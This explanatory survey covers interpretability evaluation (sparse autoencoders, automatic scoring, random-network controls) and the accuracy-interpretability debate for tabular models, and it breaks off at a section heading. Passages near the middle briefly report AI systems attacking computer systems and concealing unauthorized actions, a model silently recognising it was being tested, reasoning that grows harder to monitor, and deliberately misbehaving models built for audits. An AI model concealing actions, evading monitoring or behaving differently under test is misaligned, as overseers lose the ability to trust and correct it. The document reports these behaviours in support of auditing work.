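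The rater was Adam Jermyn, one of the study's authors, who did not know which items were features and which were neurons. Jermyn formed a hypothesis about what each item represented and scored the intervals separately against it. The rubric had four criteria:

- confidence in the explanation
- how consistently the texts fitted it
- how well it fitted the tokens that the feature or neuron makes more likely as the model's next output
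- how specific it was

Jermyn scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons. The median interval from a feature scored 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The median neuron scored 0, meaning Jermyn could not form a hypothesis about it. Higher-activity intervals fitted the explanations better than lower-activity ones.

The gap is too large to be explained by small inconsistencies in scoring. But a single rater's scores can't show how closely another person would have agreed, and this rater was testing a method the team had developed. The blinding may also have been imperfect, since a set of unrelated texts could have suggested that an item was a neuron. The criterion about next tokens deserves the most weight. The autoencoder was trained only on the neurons' activity, not on how the model then used it, so a good match on next tokens is independent support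 for a label.

This was an unusually careful inspection for 2023. Since then, researchers have trained autoencoders on much larger models, including Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. Each autoencoder can have tens of thousands of features or more, too many for any human rater to read.

### Scoring by machine

Researchers therefore had language models do the reading. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the standard procedure in 2023, for neurons, and others later applied it to features:

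1. A language model reads texts that activate the neuron or feature, with the activity marked on each token, and writes a description.
2. A language model that sees only the description predicts the activity on each token of other texts.
3. A program compares the predicted activity with the real activity, and the correlation between them is the score.

Suppose the description is "words about debt" and the new text is "the debt was repaid today". The real activity on the five words is 0, 8, 0, 3 and 0, and the predicted activity is 0, 9, 0, 0 and 0. The correlation is 0.93, even though the prediction missed "repaid". Bricken and colleagues used a version that counts only the order of the values, which gives 0.79 here.

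Bills and colleagues applied the procedure to all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) reports that only about 1,000 of them scored at least 0.8. Bricken and colleagues had Claude make 540 predictions for each feature and neuron in their small model, and features scored significantly higher than neurons. They also had Claude use the descriptions to identify which tokens a feature or neuron makes more likely as the next output. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

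The test texts affect what the score measures. Bills and colleagues mixed the strongest examples with random ones. A typical feature is inactive on almost all random text, so this mostly tests whether a description distinguishes strong activity from none. A vague description could score well even if it was wrong about all the weaker activity. To make the test harder, Bricken and colleagues drew half of their examples from across the activity intervals.

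Predicting activity token by token is also expensive. Bricken and colleagues estimated that doing so for 100,000 features on a single text of 4,096 tokens would cost between $12,500 and $25,000 at 2023 prices. Later researchers introduced cheaper yes/no versions. In detection, the language model judges whether a text contains any token that activates the feature. In fuzzing, it is given texts with some tokens marked and judges whether those tokens activate the feature.

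All of these scores are objective measures. However, Feldhus and Kopf object that the procedure uses one opaque model to explain another, so a high score could reflect the predicting model's skill at spotting patterns rather than a good description. Automated simulatability has a similar problem. Poché and colleagues found that their simulators did well even when given no explanation.

### A network that has learned nothing

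Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested the scores on versions of the Pythia language models whose parameters were wholly or partly random. The models have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. In one version, they replaced every parameter with a random number, keeping the mean and variance of each group of weights. In another, they kept the trained embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each token as it enters the network) and randomised the rest. In a third, they used Pythia's weights from before training.

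They trained sparse autoencoders on all of these and on the trained models, and drew 100 features from each autoencoder. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the descriptions and did the fuzzing test. For comparison, the team also replaced each token's embedding in the trained model with fresh noise every time the token occurred. This left nothing consistent to describe, so that version's scores should have been no better than chance.

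They were close to chance, as expected. But in the largest model, the scores of the random networks overlapped with those of the trained one. The random and trained networks were also much closer to each other than to the noise version on other common measures, such as how accurately the autoencoder reproduced the activity.

An untrained network with random weights can't produce a sensible sentence, but it still processes the same token in much the same way each time. The token "papers" always enters as the same list of numbers, and the random layers turn similar lists into similar lists. An autoencoder can therefore find a direction that responds to "papers", and one such feature was found in an untrained network. The description "the word 'papers'" is accurate and predicts the feature's activity well.

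The score correctly measures whether a description predicts when a feature is active, and for many random features the description does. But it does not show whether the network learned the feature in training, or whether the feature contributes to anything the network does. A high average score could therefore mean that the autoencoder has found what the model learned, or only that it has found the tokens in the model's vocabulary. Heap and colleagues claim only that these averages cannot show whether autoencoders find anything more in trained networks.

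They also looked for a measure that would separate the two, and tried the entropy of a feature's activity over different tokens:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

where $p_t$ is the share of the feature's activity that falls on token $t$. A feature that responds only to "papers" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose from the early layers to the later ones, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract patterns. In the random networks it tended to stay lower. Only the trained models had features with both high entropy and high scores. Entropy is no use by itself, though, because it was also consistently high in the noise version, whose features meant nothing. A feature has to respond to varied tokens and still fit a description.

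### Does the control settle the matter?

An earlier control of this kind had suggested the opposite. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries in each of their model's weight matrices. The autoencoder again found features for single tokens, such as "span" and "file", but the team could make little sense of the rest, and concluded that training creates structure beyond the statistics of the text. The researchers presumably knew which network they were looking at, so their judgement is weaker evidence than Jermyn's blinded ratings. But Heap and colleagues report that the automatic scores in the 2023 work also differed between the two networks. They see no contradiction with their own results, because scores for random networks were relatively low in their smallest models as well, and the gap narrowed as the models grew.

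A study of networks trained on board games also found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues respond that language is a special case because most words and topics are rare, so even raw text has the sparse structure that these autoencoders are designed to find. A useful concept in chess, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, is not necessarily rare.

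The best reply is to test how a feature affects the model's output. An autoencoder is trained without using the later parts of the network, so if a feature has a sensible effect on the output, the texts alone can't explain it. Bricken and colleagues held individual features at a high value while their model generated text, and the text matched the features' labels. A random network could not pass this test, because its output is noise however its features are changed.

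Even this reply has limits. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model intact and randomised parts of the autoencoder. In one design, the features' directions were random and stayed fixed throughout training. In another, the directions could move, but only a limited distance from their random starting points. In a third, the part that determines which inputs activate each feature was random, apart from a threshold. If the usual scores showed that an autoencoder had learned the right features, the fully trained ones should have won easily. They did not:

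| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the copied activity | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automatic interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Match between single features and known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Targeted changes to the model's output | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The measure in the last row matters most here because it tests a feature's effects on the model's output. These effects can show that the feature is connected to what the model does, but many different sets of features may pass the same test, including sets with random parts.

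However, some of these autoencoders were only partly random. In the design with limited movement, which matched full training on automatic interpretability, each direction could turn by up to 37 degrees. That leaves plenty of room to learn in a space of 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular.

A test with artificial data avoids this objection. Korznikov and colleagues mixed 3,200 known patterns into lists of 100 numbers and trained four types of autoencoder on them. When all the patterns were equally common, three types explained about two thirds of the variation in the data but recovered almost none of the patterns (one recovered three of the 3,200), so an autoencoder can reproduce its input fairly well using the wrong parts. The fourth type recovered 99.9%. When some patterns were much rarer than others, which is more realistic, the best type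 recovered 43% and the others between 7% and 9%, mainly the most common patterns.

### Checking automatic ratings against blinded people

None of this shows whether people would agree with an automatic judge about a given description. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, compared human and automatic judgements. They built an AI agent that describes what activates a feature, what output the feature promotes when researchers amplify it, and how the input and output are connected. For example, a feature might respond to "cat" and "kitten" and promote words such as "cute" and "lovely", because thinking of cats leads to expressions of affection. A language model then rates the account of the connection from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or higher passes.

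Two researchers with experience of sparse autoencoders rated 40 features without seeing the automatic ratings or each other's. Their ratings correlated with the automatic ones at 0.81 and 0.78. One researcher agreed with the language model on 38 of the 40 features about whether the account was good enough to pass, and the other agreed on 37.

This is better evidence than ratings from a single team member, but it covers only 40 features and one kind of rating. It does not validate the scores that Heap and colleagues tested, in which a model predicts activity. Chance could also explain much of the agreement if nearly all the explanations passed. When a second language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, repeated the ratings on a larger set of features, it agreed with the first on only 80% of pass decisions, so the 40 features may have been easier to judge than most. People and language models may also agree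 because they find the same wrong explanations plausible.

Liu and colleagues found another reason not to rely on the texts that activate a feature most strongly. Of 215 features with good descriptions of both input and output, 71% promoted something different from what activated them. One feature responds to tourism and promotes the names of destinations such as Malibu. Another responds to the word "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry". These have no apparent connection, so even a perfect description of the texts that activate the feature would not tell a reader how it affects the output.

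Strong examples can also fit more than one description. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a translation model trained on texts in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that leads the model to choose masculine words could respond to doctors or to men, and every example in those texts fits both descriptions. The model is biased if the neuron responds to doctors, but may be translating correctly if it responds to men. As with the two loan rules, telling the descriptions apart requires a case that fits only one of them, such as a sentence about a man who is not a doctor. Lee and colleagues also cite a real case, a feature for refusing requests that was identified in chat conversations but did not carry over to ordinary web text in the same model.

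### From complete explanation to tools judged by their use

By 2025, sparse autoencoders had also disappointed researchers in practical tests. Feldhus and Kopf cite results in which they did worse than linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to detect one named concept in a network's activity. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had shifted from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks towards solving practical problems directly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* now lists "ambitious" and "pragmatic" interpretability as separate research orientations.

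Other researchers have returned to studying individual neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the early polysemantic neurons. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image classifier, were easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to its architecture that left its size and training data unchanged, 99–100% of them were. Cammarata presents the argument as a working hypothesis and extends it to language models with trillions of parameters.

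testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, summarises the evidence from a companion post by Goodfire. Switching off the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised one model's error by only 2.9%, most neurons had a single role, and automatic descriptions predicted when neurons would be active. The first finding is about what the model needs in order to work, so a random network could not reproduce it. The last is the kind of result that Heap and colleagues also obtained from random networks, so it needs the same control.

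Anthropic's interpretability team, which carried out the 2023 study, has also changed its priorities. Its main aim used to be to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work likely to improve AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

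One reason is that reading a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up unauthorized actions. Investigators want to know why a model acted as it did, and its outputs alone may not reveal this.

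*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that replaces the list of features with ordinary text. One copy of a language model turns the model's internal activity into a written description, and another copy tries to reconstruct the activity from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, but does not directly reward descriptions that are true or easy to understand. In principle, the pair could therefore learn wording that helps the reconstruction but misleads a human reader.

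Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore also tested whether the descriptions were useful in practice. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions pointed to cases in which the model had recognised that it was being tested but did not say so, and the team corroborated these findings with independent methods. In another test, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave, and agents with the tool did better than agents without it.

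Because researchers had planted the misbehaviour, this test had a known correct answer, unlike Jermyn's rubric and the automatic scores. Success shows that the tool helps to find problems like the planted ones, but not that any particular description is true.

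## Tabular data: whether interpretability costs accuracy

A bank or hospital that works with tabular data can often choose between a complex model and one small enough to read. Breiman wrote that "accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods," and he rated random forests A+ for prediction but F for interpretability. He called this conflict between accuracy and simplicity the Occam dilemma, after the principle that simpler explanations are better. He advised aiming for accuracy first and then trying to understand why the model works.

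In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin calls it a "myth" that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. The claim is mainly about tables whose columns have a clear meaning, such as age or debt. On such data, Rudin argues, carefully trained small models usually predict about as well as black boxes, which are models too complicated for anyone to follow or kept secret by their owners. Rudin (2025) restates the argument in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* as a direct reply to Breiman, and bases it on the Rashomon effect, which Breiman named.

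### Three equations for the same data

Suppose a researcher has 30 variables and wants a linear equation that uses only five of them. There are 142,506 ways to choose the five, and Breiman observed that many of the resulting equations usually have an error within 1% of the lowest. He gave three examples of what such equations might look like:

$$y = 2.1 + 3.8x_3 - 0.6x_8 + 83.2x_{12} - 2.1x_{17} + 3.2x_{27}$$

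$$y = -8.9 + 4.6x_5 + 0.01x_6 + 12.0x_{15} + 17.5x_{21} + 0.2x_{22}$$

$$y = -76.7 + 9.3x_2 + 22.0x_7 - 13.2x_8 + 3.4x_{11} + 7.2x_{28}$$

Only $x_8$ appears in more than one equation, and its coefficient is 22 times as large in the third as in the first. Three researchers who each found one of these equations would disagree almost entirely about which variables matter for $y$, and they could not use the error rates to decide which equation was right.

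The same thing happens with real data. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* compares models that predict whether people will default on a loan, by shuffling the values of one variable and recording how much each model's error rises. Shuffling an external risk score raised the error of one ensemble of trees by 18%, but raised the error of an additive model with similar accuracy by only 1%. A logistic regression relied most on the share of their available credit that people had used, but shuffling that variable made no difference to the additive model's error.

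The Rashomon set makes "about equally good" exact:

$$R(\mathcal{F}, \theta) = \{f \in \mathcal{F} : \hat{L}(f) \le \hat{L}(\hat{f}) + \theta\}$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the class of models being considered, $\hat{L}(f)$ is the error of model $f$ on the training data, $\hat{f}$ is the model with the lowest such error, and $\theta$ is the chosen margin. If the best loan tree misclassifies 20% of past loans and $\theta$ is 0.01, the set contains every tree in the class that misclassifies at most 21%. The Rashomon ratio is the share of models in $\mathcal{F}$ that belong to the set.

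Breiman saw this multiplicity as a reason not to treat any one equation as a description of nature. Rudin also concludes that if a data set has many good models, at least one of them is probably simple.

### From noise to a simple model

Two papers supply the theory. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, studied when a large Rashomon set must contain a simple model. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, asked why the good models often make up such a large share. Together they give an argument in five steps:

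1. The outcome is partly random. Two applicants with identical records may differ in whether they repay, because one of them later loses a job. This noise makes a model's errors vary more from case to case.
2. With more variation, the error on the training data is a less reliable guide to the error on new data. Complex models are especially likely to fit accidents of the training sample.
3. An analyst notices this on held-out data and switches to a simpler class of models, such as shallower trees.
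4. In the simpler class, a larger share of the models is nearly as good as the best one.
5. If models from an even simpler class can closely approximate these good models, some of those simpler models are good as well.

A small calculation illustrates the first step. If a model is wrong on a share $e$ of cases, the variance of its errors (counting 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer) is $e(1-e)$. For a model that is wrong 10% of the time, this is 0.09. Now suppose that chance reverses 20% of the outcomes. The model's error rate rises to

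$$0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.26$$

and the variance rises to $0.26 \times 0.74 \approx 0.19$, about twice as much.

For the third step, the 2023 paper reports an experiment on four real data sets. As the researchers added noise to the outcomes, the usual method of choosing a tree's depth on held-out data selected shallower trees. They also found the pattern in the fourth step on 19 data sets and proved it for decision trees under certain assumptions. It occurs because the number of bad trees grows much faster than the number of good ones as trees get deeper.

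The fifth step has a geometric proof, in which each model is a point and models that make similar predictions are close together. If every complex model has a simple one within a distance $\delta$, then any ball of radius $\delta$ that fits inside the Rashomon set contains a simple model. If four such balls fit without overlapping, the set contains at least four simple models.

Chance gives another way to see why the share of good models matters. If a share $r$ of the complex models is good, and $m$ simple models are scattered among them at random, the probability that at least one simple model is good is about

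$$1 - (1-r)^m$$

If $r$ is 1%, 459 simple models are enough for a 99% chance that at least one is good. If $r$ is 0.01%, it takes about 46,000. But as Semenova and colleagues acknowledge, real simple models are not a random sample. They may all share a limitation. For example, no linear model can describe a risk of reoffending that falls with age and then levels off, so there could be many good models for the data with no linear ones among them.

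### Where the argument applies

The conclusion therefore depends on the data being noisy enough and the simple class being flexible enough to approximate the complex one. The proof also requires that models with similar predictions have similar errors. Analysts can't check all of this directly, because the Rashomon set that matters for new cases depends on errors over the whole population. But if several standard algorithms predict about equally well on held-out data, the Rashomon set is probably large and a search for a simple model is more likely to succeed.

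Even when all the conditions hold, the theory does not guarantee an interpretable model. In these proofs, a "simpler" class is a smaller or less flexible one, and people may not be able to understand its models or the features they use.

The argument is weaker for images and language because their labels contain much less noise. In Rudin's example, a photograph of a chair always shows a chair, but applicants with the same record don't all repay their loans. A more complex model can therefore keep improving instead of just fitting noise. The fifth step is also harder to satisfy, since a short rule about individual pixels cannot come close to the accuracy of a network that recognises a chair anywhere in a picture. Rudin accepts that neural networks dominate both fields, but argues that image models can still be partly interpretable without losing accuracy, for example by comparing parts of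 a picture with stored prototypes.

Breiman's own comparison of trees and forests mostly fits this account. The forest improved on the tree least for the diabetes data, where both were often wrong, and most for the letters and shuttle data, where the forest was rarely wrong. The glass data are an exception, because the forest was often wrong but still made far fewer errors than the tree. A high error rate therefore does not guarantee that a simple tree will do as well as a forest.

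### Evidence that readable models keep up

The best-known example is a set of credit records that FICO, an American credit scoring company, released for a competition in 2018. The organisers asked for black boxes with explanations, because they did not expect a readable model to be accurate enough. These are results from *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*:

| Model | Accuracy on held-out data |
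|---|---|
| Random forest | 69.7% |
| Neural network with eight layers | 72.2% |
| Boosted trees | 72.3% |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% |
| Additive model with two layers | 73.8% |
| Additive model with at most 11 features | 72.4% |
| Decision tree with seven end points | about 72% |

Boosted trees are an ensemble in which each new tree corrects the remaining errors of the earlier ones. Most of the figures varied by around two percentage points between test samples, so the exact order means little, but there is no sign that the readable models are less accurate. The seven-point tree is easy to follow and took 8.1 seconds to find.

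The paper seems too optimistic in treating this success as a hint of what interpretable models could achieve on a much broader range of problems. The records appear to come from an unusually high-risk group, and no model was much more than 73% accurate. The theory predicts the smallest gap on noisy data like these, so the result is weak evidence about tables with less noise.

Similar evidence came in 2001 from Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scoring models at the same company. He told Breiman that scorecards with 27 to 36 characteristics performed equally well. One scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman replied that this was an exception, but Rudin now argues that it is the norm.

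In criminal justice, a rule list with three rules, based on age, sex and past offences, had error rates similar to those of COMPAS on records from Broward County, Florida. COMPAS is a proprietary tool that American courts use to assess the risk of reoffending, and it needs more than 130 pieces of information. The comparison is a strong argument against paying for COMPAS, but it is weaker evidence that interpretable models match other machine learning models, because experts designed COMPAS by hand and a well-trained ensemble might be more accurate. However, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* cites other studies in which standard and interpretable methods predicted reoffending about equally well.

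Rudin also reports a case in which interpretability improved accuracy. A team that predicted fires and explosions in New York's manholes found that algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed data set. Power engineers could understand the simpler models, so they pointed out errors in the data and false assumptions. Correcting these helped more than changing the algorithm, a benefit that a benchmark with fixed data can't measure.

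Single cases may be unrepresentative, so larger comparisons matter more. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an older study by Hand, which found that simple models often had over 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a standard collection of data sets. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine learning methods on 20 data sets, in 68,500 runs, and concluded that there is no strict trade-off. This means that interpretability does not always reduce accuracy, though it may still do so on some of the data sets.

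In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) tested a new additive model on a large benchmark of tabular data. It ranked in the top third of about 30 methods, both for predicting numbers and for predicting classes. This makes it competitive, though several methods may still be more accurate.

### Household incomes and hospital stays

*Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko, 2025) reports a case where the simplest model was much less accurate. The models predicted household income from an American survey with 4,000 respondents and 15,000 variables. A decision tree with four end points, which a person can read as four sentences, explained 28% of the variance in income among people outside the training data. An ensemble of 500 boosted trees explained 55%, but reading it in the same way would take 32,000 sentences.

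They then looked for a smaller model inside the ensemble. Every path from the top of a tree to one of its nodes is a possible rule, and the algorithm selects a limited number of these and gives each a weight. The new model predicts someone's income by adding up the contributions of the rules that the person satisfies. With ten rules, it explained 50% of the variance.

Liu and colleagues did the same for 21,023 stays in intensive care, predicting how long each patient would remain there:

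| Model | Household income | Intensive care stay |
|---|---|---|
| Single tree | 28% | 21% |
| Ten extracted rules | 50% | 31% |
| Full ensemble | 55% | 32% |

The ten rules closed 81% of the gap between the tree and the ensemble on the income data and 91% on the intensive care data. Across 25 other data sets, models with ten rules typically explained about 90% as much variance as the full ensemble.

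The improvement probably arises because rules in a sum can combine. A tree with four end points can predict only four different incomes, however well an algorithm chooses them. Ten rules that each add something or nothing can produce up to $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ different predictions. The four-point tree did badly even though the income data are noisy, since even the ensemble left 45% of the variance unexplained. So noise can make it likely that some simple model will do well, but not that any particular kind will.

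Both sides can cite these results. On the income data, interpretability reduced accuracy by 27 percentage points if only a single small tree counts as readable, but by five if the ten rules also count.

### Why the cost is hard to measure

The cost of limiting a model to size $k$ can be written as

$$\text{cost}(k) = A_{\text{complex}} - \max_{\text{size}(f) \le k} A(f)$$

where $A$ is accuracy on new data, $A_{\text{complex}}$ is the accuracy of the best complex model, and the second term is the accuracy of the best model that is small enough. Researchers disagree about every part of this formula.

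Breiman and Rudin disagree first about which models count as simple. Rudin suspects that Breiman had in mind only linear models and trees grown by CART, the tree algorithm he helped to create in the 1980s. Rudin includes any model that fits on an index card or a sheet of paper, such as an additive model with a separate curve for each feature. Curves can fit the data much better than straight lines, so including these models reduces the measured loss of accuracy. Billa's comparison of 16 interpretable methods on 216 data sets also shows that the choice of model matters. Additive models and short formulas found by computer search performed best when the target was a number, but no method was consistently best when it was a class.

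However, a broad definition of interpretability can hide a loss of accuracy. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that additive models with pairs of features often have graphs so irregular that people can't interpret them or check them against what they know. Koike's alternative restricts the effect of each pair to a simple, smooth shape. On six data sets, it was about as accurate as ordinary additive models and came close to those with unrestricted pairs. If Koike is right about the graphs, some of the evidence that interpretable models are as accurate as others comes from models that few people could interpret.

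The measured loss of accuracy also depends on which complex model is used for comparison. A weak one makes the loss look small, as may be the case with COMPAS. On the FICO data, the random forest did worse than every other model in the table, so a researcher who used it as the only black box would conclude that readable models are more accurate.

Still, nobody can be sure of having found the best small model. CART can fail badly because it chooses one split at a time. Suppose people repay if exactly one of two facts is true of them, and all four combinations are equally common. Splitting on either fact alone leaves half of the people on each side repaying, so neither split improves CART's criterion, and CART may split on something irrelevant. A tree with three tests would always be right, and an algorithm that compares whole trees can find it. An algorithm of this kind produced the seven-point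 tree for the FICO data.

Even among methods for extracting rules from ensembles, the differences are large. With the same limit on the number of rules, the method of Liu and colleagues explained about 50% more variance than its closest competitor when the original trees had seven levels, and about 8% more when they had three. The older method's loss of accuracy was therefore partly due to its algorithm, not just the limit on size. Reducing that loss may require more computing time, though. Billa found that methods which explicitly search for small models took significantly longer to train.

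Researchers' preferences can also bias these comparisons. Rudin warns that researchers tend to tune their own method more carefully than its rivals and leave out data sets on which it does badly, which can create an apparent difference where there is none. This applies equally to researchers who favour interpretable models. An influential chart of the supposed trade-off, from an American military research programme, was not based on data. It placed kinds of model along axes for accuracy and explainability that had no units.

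### Reading a curve of accuracy against size

A better chart plots one algorithm's accuracy on held-out data against the number of rules, with a line at the top for the full ensemble's accuracy. The distance between the curve and that line is the measured loss in accuracy at each size. The slope of the curve shows how much accuracy another rule adds.

Liu and colleagues draw such a curve for a data set on wind, marking models with 3, 7, 16 and 39 rules as examples. Accuracy rises steeply up to 16 rules and then hardly changes, so the 39-rule model has little advantage over the 16-rule one. Below 16, each rule removed lowers accuracy, so the analyst has to choose between accuracy and a simpler model.

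The analyst still has to decide where to stop on the steep part of the curve. A penalty on size, like the one used to train rule sets, doesn't remove that decision, because the analyst has to choose how large the penalty is. Semenova, Rudin and Parr propose choosing the stopping point automatically, using the Rashomon ratio, which is the share of good models in a class. On all 52 data sets they tried, making the class more complex first reduced the error and then mainly reduced the ratio, and the turning point was often a good place to stop. Their method balances error against the complexity of the class, but doesn't consider who will read the model.

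A curve also shows only the models that its algorithm found. A better algorithm might raise the left side of the curve and so reduce the apparent loss of accuracy. Trying a different kind of complex model might raise the right side, even if it looks flat. And if the analyst uses the same held-out data to choose a point on the curve and to report its accuracy, the reported accuracy will probably be slightly too high.

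The choice of measure for the horizontal axis is a bigger problem. Liu and colleagues repeated the wind analysis, limiting the total number of conditions or the number of different features in each rule instead of the number of rules. Accuracy was similar, but the models were quite different, with shorter rules in one case and fewer features in the other. In *Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models*, Schneider and Thomas instead measure the number of features, how many of them interact, and how many have effects that change direction. A model can be simple by one of these measures and complicated by another, and we cannot tell from accuracy which measure is closest to what readers find easy.

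The intensive care model, for example, has ten rules, but they contain 19 conditions, and four of the rules use the patient's number of diagnoses. A doctor who wants to know how that number affects the prediction has to combine all four. A tree with ten end points would be the same size if researchers count rules or end points, but to get a prediction from it, the doctor would follow a single path instead of checking every rule and adding up the results.

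Even if size is a poor proxy for interpretability, the curve can show that extra rules don't improve prediction, though not that removing them helps anyone. In the experiments with apartment prices, people found a model with two visible features much easier to predict than one with eight, but they were no better at catching its mistakes. To find out what people gain in exchange for lower accuracy, researchers would have to give them the models with 3, 7, 16 and 39 rules, set them a task, and plot each model's accuracy against people's scores.

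## The pneumonia model: reasons for accepting lower accuracy

Careful training can often make a readable model about as accurate as a complex one. When it can't, someone has to decide whether readability is worth the loss of accuracy. The best-known example is an American research project from the mid-1990s, which tried to predict which patients with pneumonia would die. Hospitals could then admit patients at high risk and treat the others at home, which costs less and spares them the dangers of a hospital stay. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how the project chose logistic regression over a more accurate neural network.

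### Why asthma seemed to protect patients

On one data set, the project's neural networks had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a patient who died as being at higher risk than one who survived. On a second data set, the neural networks' AUC was only about 0.02 higher.

The project also tried a method that learned if-then rules. It was less accurate than the networks, but people could read its rules. One rule predicted that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. This pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than the others. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit might have sent patients with asthma home without the care that had kept earlier patients alive.

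The team assumed that the networks had learned the same pattern. It knew several ways to repair this, such as removing the asthma variable or training without asthma patients, but rejected the networks because it couldn't tell what else needed repair. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received extra care, a network might have recommended sending them home too. The logistic regression model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the team only had to change one weight to correct it.

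The loss of accuracy from this decision is less clear than the first pair of figures suggests. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, compared eight methods on the second data set, which covered 14,199 patients from 78 hospitals. They used each model to select the patients most likely to survive, then counted how many of those patients died. The models' error rates were within 1% of one another whether they selected 10% of patients or 60%, so choosing a readable model sacrificed little accuracy on these data.

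### A model that doctors could edit

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the same 14,199 patients with an additive model that also allows for pairs of features:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here $p$ is the predicted risk of death and $\beta_0$ sets the average risk. Each $f_j$ is a graph of how many points one feature, such as age, adds to or subtracts from the patient's score. Each $f_{ij}$ is a heat map that shows the same for a pair of features. The model had 56 terms, including ten of the 1,035 possible pairs.

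| Model | AUC for pneumonia deaths |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest | 0.846 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 |
| Additive model without pairs | 0.854 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 |

The additive model with pairs scored highest, but the comparison did not include a neural network. It beat logistic regression by 0.014, and the earlier networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02, so the additive model probably recovered most of the lost accuracy.

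The model also learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. A doctor can delete that term or redraw it. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that asthma takes 0.3 points off the score of a patient who would otherwise have a 10% risk. The model then predicts 7.6%. If the doctor changes −0.3 to +0.3, it predicts 13.0%. But the data can't show whether +0.3 is right, because they contain hardly any information about what happens to asthma patients without intensive care.

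Caruana and colleagues do not report the AUC after such an edit. It would probably fall a little, because the asthma patients in the test data had also received intensive care and mostly survived.

### What held-out accuracy leaves out

That probable fall in AUC is the basis of the first justification for accepting lower accuracy, which is that held-out accuracy measures only part of what the hospital wants. The models estimate

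$$P(\text{death} \mid \text{patient's features, usual care})$$

but the decision depends on

$$P(\text{death} \mid \text{patient's features, sent home})$$

Suppose that 5% of asthma patients die with usual care and 20% would die at home. A model that predicts 5% would score very well on held-out data but would be dangerous to use for deciding whom to admit. All 14,199 patients had been in hospital, so no test on those data could have revealed the problem.

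Accuracy can also mislead when the data are sound, because some mistakes are worse than others. *The use of misclassification costs to learn rule based decision support models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995), a paper from the same project, points out that the most accurate model may not catch enough of the high-risk patients. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 100 need hospital care. One model misses 60 of them and admits 20 people unnecessarily, so it is right 92% of the time. Another misses 20 and admits 100 unnecessarily, so it is right 88% of the time. If missing a patient is twenty times as bad as an unnecessary admission, the first model's mistakes do as much harm as 1,220 unnecessary admissions, and the second's as much as 500.

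Both points are good reasons not to choose a model by its accuracy alone, but neither is enough to justify choosing a readable one. Solving the first problem requires data on patients treated at home, which would have to be interpreted carefully because doctors mostly send home the patients they already think are safe. The hospital can eliminate the second by adjusting the threshold for admission or by training the model with the right weights for each type of error, which is possible for a neural network too.

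### Finding and correcting errors

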